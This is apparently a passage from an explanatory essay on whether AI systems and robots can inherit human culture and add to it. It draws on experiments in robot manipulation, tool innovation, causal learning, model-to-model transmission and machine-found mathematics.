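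Finally, he expected car repair, plumbing and surgery to resist automation for longer, and they have. In a 2025 experiment at Johns Hopkins University, a robot autonomously carried out a stage of gallbladder removal on eight sets of organs from dead pigs. This was impressive, but still a long way from operating on living patients.

The overall order is right so far, but most of it was easy to guess. OpenAI announced its o3 model a week before the essay appeared. The model did far better than earlier ones at difficult mathematics and programming, and robots already lagged behind such models. Someone who expected the trends of 2024 to continue would have made nearly the same list without considering evolution.

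Running would have been a harder and more useful skill to forecast. It evolved long ago, and outrunning a predator has obvious value, so it meets both of Erdil's conditions for a skill that should be hard to reproduce in machines. He wrote about jobs and made no prediction about races, so he didn't get this wrong, but his theory gave no reason to expect that robots would cut their half-marathon time by two-thirds in a year. He could correctly reply that animals still run more efficiently and over rougher ground. But the theory would then be about matching everything evolution achieved, and most employers only need a machine that does the job.

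### Data, simulation, feedback and better hands

The engineering account gives a simpler explanation for robots' progress in running. Simulation makes practice easy, a stopwatch gives an exact score, and national pride and company investment led to better motors. Programming and mathematics also have answers that are easy to check, and vision systems had plenty of labelled photographs to learn from. Laundry is hard to simulate well and hard to score, as the argument about sponge-waving shows.

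The two pretraining experiments are better evidence than this list of successes, because the developers changed the training data while the evolutionary age of the tasks stayed the same. Success rates rose from zero to 52% in one experiment and from 9% to 56% in the other. Physical Intelligence accepts that evolution tuned people for physical work, but it similarly attributes Moravec's paradox mainly to a shortage of data, because people don't write down how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan.

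The results don't rule out Erdil's idea that animals have better ways of learning. Some developers now pretrain on around 20,000 hours of robot recordings. A child who handled things for six hours a day would take about nine years to match that. A nine-year-old is far better with unfamiliar objects than any current robot, so the amount of experience can't fully explain the difference. But the child also has a sense of touch and chooses what to try next, while most of the robot recordings come from people steering crude grippers. The comparison would be fairer if robots had collected the same number of hours with sensitive hands and some freedom to experiment.

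Investment also explains less about progress in robot hands than about progress in running. Heinrich Ernst had a computer-controlled hand stacking blocks at MIT in 1961, and companies have since put large sums into robot arms, but most arms still use two parallel fingers or suction cups. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for ordinary industrial work, so spending more on training neural networks may not help if the hand wears out or has no sense of touch.

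Holson's three unclaimed tasks give a small test of these explanations. Primates have opened fruit with their hands for tens of millions of years, but buttons and self-closing doors are recent inventions. If the age of a skill determined how hard it is for robots, only the orange task should remain unclaimed. Physical Intelligence attributes two of the failures to its gripper, which can't peel an orange without a tool and is too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve.

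## Whether machines can inherit human culture and add to it

Physical Intelligence's comparison model, which was trained on text and images but not on robot recordings, never completed a chore. Its training data presumably included many descriptions of frying pans and how to wash them. A machine can now learn from a large share of what people have written down, but it does so without the childhood through which people normally acquire their culture.

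A child handles things first, then hears words for them from people who notice what she is looking at. She learns to read later, at about six. Pretraining mixes chemistry textbooks, court rulings and nursery rhymes in no such order, and nobody responds to how the model interprets them. Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024), in *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, contrast this training on text with the interaction and varied sensory data from which children learn language.

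The statistician Cosma Shalizi (CRS, 2025) points out that culture passes between minds only through something outside them, such as speech, a diagram or the movements of someone demonstrating a skill. A model trained on text receives only the part of culture that was written down.

It also keeps little of each document. In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview from October 2025, Patel estimates how much of its reading a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights can store. At 16 bits per weight and 15 trillion tokens of training text, that comes to

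$$\frac{70\times10^{9}\times 16\ \text{bits}}{15\times10^{12}\ \text{tokens}} \approx 0.07\ \text{bits per token}$$

Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, calls the result a "hazy recollection" of the internet. Text in the prompt is much more accessible to the model, which uses about 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token. Patel notes that this is 35 million times more than the model stores per token of training data. The ratio exaggerates the difference, because 17 bits are enough to identify any of the model's 128,000 possible tokens, so most of those kilobytes must be workspace. But it helps explain why models answer questions about a book much better when the relevant chapter is in the prompt.

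### Squirrels, zebras and ghosts

Sutton thinks human writing is the wrong place to start. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, he defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Animals learn to do this by trying things and seeing what happens. A language model learns to predict what a person would say, but gets no feedback from what happens afterwards on whether that was the right thing to say. Sutton argues that without a standard of what is right, training can't give the model prior knowledge. He would rather study what people share with other animals. "If we understood a squirrel, I think we'd be almost all the way there," he told Patel, and he described language as a thin veneer on top.

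Patel objected, citing Henrich, that no one could work out alone all the steps needed to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely. Sutton agreed, but considered learning from others a small addition to trial and error. He also said that imitation is not a basic learning process in animals. That claim is hard to reconcile with the chimpanzees and bumblebees that learned to open boxes only after others had shown them how.

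He argues more convincingly that a toddler watching an adult open a box has the same problem as a robot learning from film, because neither can see the commands that move the demonstrator's muscles. A language model in training gets the exact token it should have produced, so it doesn't have to work out how to produce what it observes, which is the part of copying that takes a child the most practice.

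Patel also asked about the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is more like planning, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. The distinction is reasonable, but in drawing it he concedes that a model that started by predicting text can go on to learn from a goal. He still forecasts that his bitter lesson will apply to language models too, and that systems learning from experience will overtake them. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a critical commentary, finds the forecast reasonable but his description of language models deeply confused. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton has also said that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, a larger share than the word "veneer" suggests.

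Karpathy answered him with the example of a newborn zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes and so, like Zador's colt, must have inherited most of the skill. Engineers can't rerun evolution, so they need another way to get a network to the point where trial and error works. At OpenAI, Karpathy had worked on a program that lacked such a starting point. It was supposed to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse, but it pressed keys and clicked so aimlessly that it hardly ever earned a reward.

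He therefore calls pretraining "crappy evolution", the version practical with today's technology. In his essay, which MarketNews reprinted, he describes pretraining as one solution to the "cold start problem". He thinks the systems it produces are more like ghosts than animals, because they have no bodies and imitate the documents that people left behind. In *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts*, Hua quotes his suggestion that ghosts may be to animals what planes are to birds.

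Patel objected that evolution gave people a way of learning, while pretraining mostly gives a model knowledge. Karpathy replied that pretraining does both, and that the knowledge may hold models back because they rely on it too much. He would like to remove most of it and keep a "cognitive core" that can reason and look things up. Nobody has shown that knowledge and reasoning can be separated so cleanly. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* mentions the argument that training resembles evolution but reports that no known experiments bear on it, so "crappy evolution" is best taken as a description of what pretraining is useful for.

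The evidence since then favours Karpathy on mathematics and programming, where models that began by imitating people later learned from checked answers. It favours Sutton on physical survival, since no machine could live in a park for a year, finding its own food and repairing its own nest, as a squirrel does. But a machine can evidently do research-level mathematics without being anything like a squirrel, so understanding the squirrel can't be most of the way to replicating everything people do.

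### Models as libraries

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare language models with writing, print and libraries, which let people use what others have found out. They think it is a mistake to compare the models with animals or people at all. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the model's answers.

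They also compare models with markets. A price condenses an enormous amount of information about who wants a product and how hard it is to make, and people can act on the price without knowing most of the details. A model similarly condenses a huge body of text, but unlike a library catalogue, it also lets people rearrange that text, for example by turning ornate prose into plain language.

According to Farrell and colleagues, these technologies lack the ability to perceive a changing world, act on it and revise their beliefs, so people have to do that part. They say larger models won't change this, although they accept that a different kind of artificial system might one day have this ability. *AI as Social Technology*, a later restatement, still calls it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

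The view of models as cultural technologies convincingly explains where their abilities come from, but it is weaker as an account of what they can't do. Unlike a library, a model can try ten thousand proofs and keep the one that works, and companies now train models on mathematics and programming in much this way. A system can therefore inherit human culture and still learn from the results of its own attempts.

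Farrell and colleagues also make the more testable prediction that models should be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare or new ones, because they reproduce the patterns in their training data. If so, models would preserve the common parts of a culture better than the rare ones, and they would struggle with problems that call for invention.

### Finding a new use for a teapot

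The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and two colleagues had already tested this in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023). They asked 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models to solve problems without the usual tool. To draw a circle without a compass, for example, participants could choose a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. People associate the ruler with a compass, but only the teapot has a round edge to trace. In a separate task, participants picked the object that "goes best" with the compass. The right answer there was the ruler.

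| | Goes best with the usual tool | Would do the job |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88% | 85% |
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73% | 59% |
| Claude | 70% | 58% |
| FLAN-T5 | 75% | 46% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 9% |

Guessing would be right 33% of the time. The oldest of the OpenAI models, text-davinci-003, did far worse than that on the second task, so it systematically favored the associated object, as one would expect of a system that had learned which words go together.

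The 9.3-point gap between GPT-4 and the children is much less impressive. With standard errors of 4.3 and 3.2, it isn't quite large enough to rule out chance. The children also watched animations while the models got only text, although Yiu and colleagues say that children tested later did well with text alone.

Newer models soon did better. For *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025), Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado wrote 20 new problems so that no model could have read the answers, and added a second tempting but useless object to each. Asked to sweep a floor without a broom, GPT-3.5 never chose the correct object, a wig, rejecting it as "a hair accessory and not a cleaning tool". When told to consider each object in turn, GPT-4o chose the wig every time and compared its strands to bristles. With this prompt, GPT-4o got 86% of the problems right in the second experiment, compared with 88% for adults.

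With nine objects to choose from, adults scored 79% and GPT-4o 71%, though the researchers did not try the step-by-step prompt there. Showing pictures of the objects instead of their names made little difference to people or GPT-4o, but it cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 75% to 47%. The experiment included no children, and its models date from 2024. It is good evidence that the gap was closing fast, and that a model can learn a lot about what objects could be used for by reading about them. But choosing an object from a list is much easier than noticing a suitable one, such as the teapot, in a kitchen.

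Yiu and colleagues also gave children a machine that lights up when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. It may need one blicket or two. The words and the machine are new, so nothing a child has been told will help. With three blocks, there are eight ways to choose which are blickets and two possible rules, which makes 16 possibilities. If the red and blue blocks together light the machine, eight remain. If red alone fails, four remain. If blue alone also fails, only two remain, and the machine needs two blickets in both, so three well-chosen trials have settled the rule.

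Four-year-olds explored the machine without instructions and worked out how to make it go. The researchers then described the children's trials in words to ChatGPT and two Google models, which failed to find the right rule. The article does not report the models' scores. Some models cited the team's own earlier papers as the source of their answers, so they did not fail for lack of access to research on the problem.

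In 2025 Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues ran the task with newer models that could choose their own trials. The models handled the one-blicket rule well but often missed the two-blicket rule, even when the evidence for it was just as good. Adults are more prone to this mistake than young children, so the models may have inherited an adult habit from their training text. Having the models list possible rules and cross out those the evidence excluded reduced the bias a good deal.

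### Copying between machines

Machines can also inherit knowledge by means other than training on documents. Avishkar Bhoopchand and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that a program could learn by watching another player in real time. The program controlled a figure in a simulated landscape and earned points for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. It didn't know the order, but sometimes it could follow a second player who did, until that player disappeared partway through.

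The program learned by trial and error, with no recordings of people and no instruction to imitate. It first learned to follow, then to carry on alone from memory. Afterwards it could learn a new route from a single demonstration by a human player, though it had trained only with scripted ones. It failed to learn this when researchers removed any one of its memory, the demonstrator's disappearances or a side task of predicting where the other player was. Sutton could welcome the result, since it suggests that imitation can develop from the kind of learning he favours. The result is also evidence that imitation matters, because copying improved the program's performance.

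In 2024, Jonathan Cook and colleagues went beyond copying a route and built a ratchet, in which each generation improves on the last. Each new program could watch a member of the previous generation, but less and less as it learned, so it had to start making its own discoveries. On tasks such as finding a short route through a set of points, later generations outperformed a single program with the same total amount of experience. One likely reason is that networks get stuck in early habits, and a new network can copy what its predecessor did well without inheriting those habits. The programs had to balance copying with discovery, and those that had trained with demonstrators that were always right relied on them too heavily.

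Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, experimented with small wheeled robots that watched one another's movements through a camera and copied them. The cameras and wheels introduced errors, so the copies varied without anyone programming them to, and some patterns of movement lasted long enough to count as traditions. Winfield later began work on robots that tell each other stories. The teller tries out an action in an internal simulation and describes it in words, and the listener runs the description in its own simulation. By 2022 this research had produced few results, but it is an unusual attempt to have machines pass on what they worked out themselves.

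Language models pass things on more easily because they already share a language. In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had groups of 24 to 200 models play a naming game. In each round, two models each picked a name from a list and scored if the names matched. Each model had a record of only its own last few rounds, yet whole groups settled on one name. Groups also tended to favour certain names even when the models showed no preference when tested alone, and a minority that kept picking a different name could switch the whole group to it.

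A shared name is a convention that doesn't improve over time. In work from the same year, Jérémy Perez and colleagues had models retell a text down a chain, as in the game of telephone. The stories drifted towards the model's usual tone and length, and drifted further when the instructions were loose. Models can copy a file perfectly, but they lose that advantage when they have to reword it.

Something similar can happen when companies train models on the output of earlier ones. Suppose that one document in a thousand mentions a rare technique, and the next model learns from a sample of 1,000. The chance that the sample misses the technique altogether is

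$$(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 37\%$$

and once it is gone, no later generation can recover it from the model's output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on one another's text did lose the rarer material and eventually produced nonsense. Other researchers found that keeping the original human text in the mix largely prevents this. Libraries have always done the same for people, who can go back to an old book when the latest account of it leaves something out.

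Karpathy said in October 2025 that language models "don't really have culture". He imagined one model writing a book for others to read, or setting problems for another to solve, and said that nobody had yet done the second convincingly. A team led by Andrew Zhao had published an early version of it in May 2025, in which one model invented programming tasks and improved by solving them. Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and comment, provided a larger natural experiment in January 2026. Ming Li and colleagues analysed it and found plenty of variety, but the agents hardly changed in response to one another and none gained a lasting following. Putting many models in contact is evidently not enough to make culture accumulate.

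### Adding to mathematics

Mathematics is the best place to look for contributions from machines, because anyone can check whether a result is right. One example is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of the eight used in the school method. Applying his method twice handles four-by-four matrices with $7^2 = 49$ multiplications. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that a system called AlphaEvolve had found a method that takes 48 for four-by-four matrices of complex numbers.

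AlphaEvolve accumulates improvements through its own ratchet. A language model suggests changes to a program, a computer scores each new version, and the model then suggests changes to the best ones. Its suggestions are much better than random changes because it was trained on so much code. The scoring provides the check against the truth that Gopnik and her colleagues found missing in models that learn only from text.

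Three researchers in France, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic, took up the method within weeks and derived a version that needs no complex numbers. This is better evidence of a contribution to culture than the announcement was, because other people understood the result, kept it and improved it.

A machine that is only drawing on human knowledge can easily appear to be adding to it. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks these problems, pointed out that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that people had already published. This was useful, since the mathematicians who cared about the problems had missed them, but GPT-5 hadn't solved the problems itself.

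Machines did better in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 and Harmonic's Aristotle system solved Erdős problem 728, about when one product of factorials divides another. Aristotle wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that the machines had solved the problem more or less on their own, but added that similar results, proved by similar methods, had already been published.

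Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but people still have to confirm that it answers the intended question. In this case, Erdős's wording allowed a trivial solution, so the website's users had to work out what he meant. They also had to search for earlier proofs. Mathematicians still need to judge whether a formally checked result is new and important.

AI companies have announced many more results since then, some more certain than others. Results with a Lean proof of a clearly stated theorem are about as certain as mathematics gets. Those that exist only as manuscripts still need specialists to check them for errors, and machines can write manuscripts much faster than specialists can read them. A long proof that nobody has had time to understand may be correct, but it hasn't yet added to anyone's understanding of mathematics.

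The checked results refute the strong claim that models can only pass on what people already knew. A defender of the cultural-technology view could reply that these proofs recombine known methods, as the proof of problem 728 apparently did, but so do most proofs by people. Narayanan's point about verifiers supports a better reply. Mathematical results are easy to check, so these proofs don't show that a machine could add to a culture's knowledge of medicine or cooking, where checking is harder.

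For now, machines also depend on human institutions to build on earlier discoveries. A model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so it doesn't learn from its own discoveries. These reach later models through journals, websites and code archives that people built for one another.

### What people never wrote down

One problem that Gjerde and colleagues posed was how to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife. The best choice was a ruler, which 80% of people chose. GPT-4o did very badly, even when it assessed each object in turn. It judged the ruler not sharp enough and usually chose the peeler. Rulers generally aren't sharp enough to cut things, but people who have handled rulers and cucumbers know that a cucumber is soft enough for a thin, hard edge. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that this may be difficult to learn without touching things.

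Even scientists, who write down more than most people, leave out a lot. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser and found none that had succeeded from published papers alone. The successful laboratories had all been in contact with people who had already built the laser, and some of those people didn't realise which details of their own design mattered. A model trained on every paper about the laser would presumably have lacked the same knowledge as laboratories that relied only on the papers.

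Writing also leaves out timing. In conversation, people usually start to reply about a fifth of a second after the other person stops, so they have planned the answer while still listening. A transcript preserves the order of the words but doesn't record this timing. A potter shaping wet clay and a nurse handling a frightened patient both have to coordinate timing and pressure, but written instructions for either job would fill less than a page and leave out most of this detail.

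Some human culture is unavailable to machines only because nobody has recorded it. Shalizi counts sound recording, like writing, as a cultural technology because it changed how music passes from one person to another. Cameras and sensor gloves may do the same for some manual skills. Other parts of culture are harder to capture because a good teacher watches learners and corrects their mistakes, while a recording of an expert contains few beginner's mistakes and no corrections.

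Bhoopchand's program resembles an apprentice more than any language model does, since it could follow a person it had never encountered and remember the route after she had gone. But the program could see everything it needed to copy. A robot learning to grate manioc or fasten a strip of grass would still have to learn for itself how hard to press, because it could not see that by watching.
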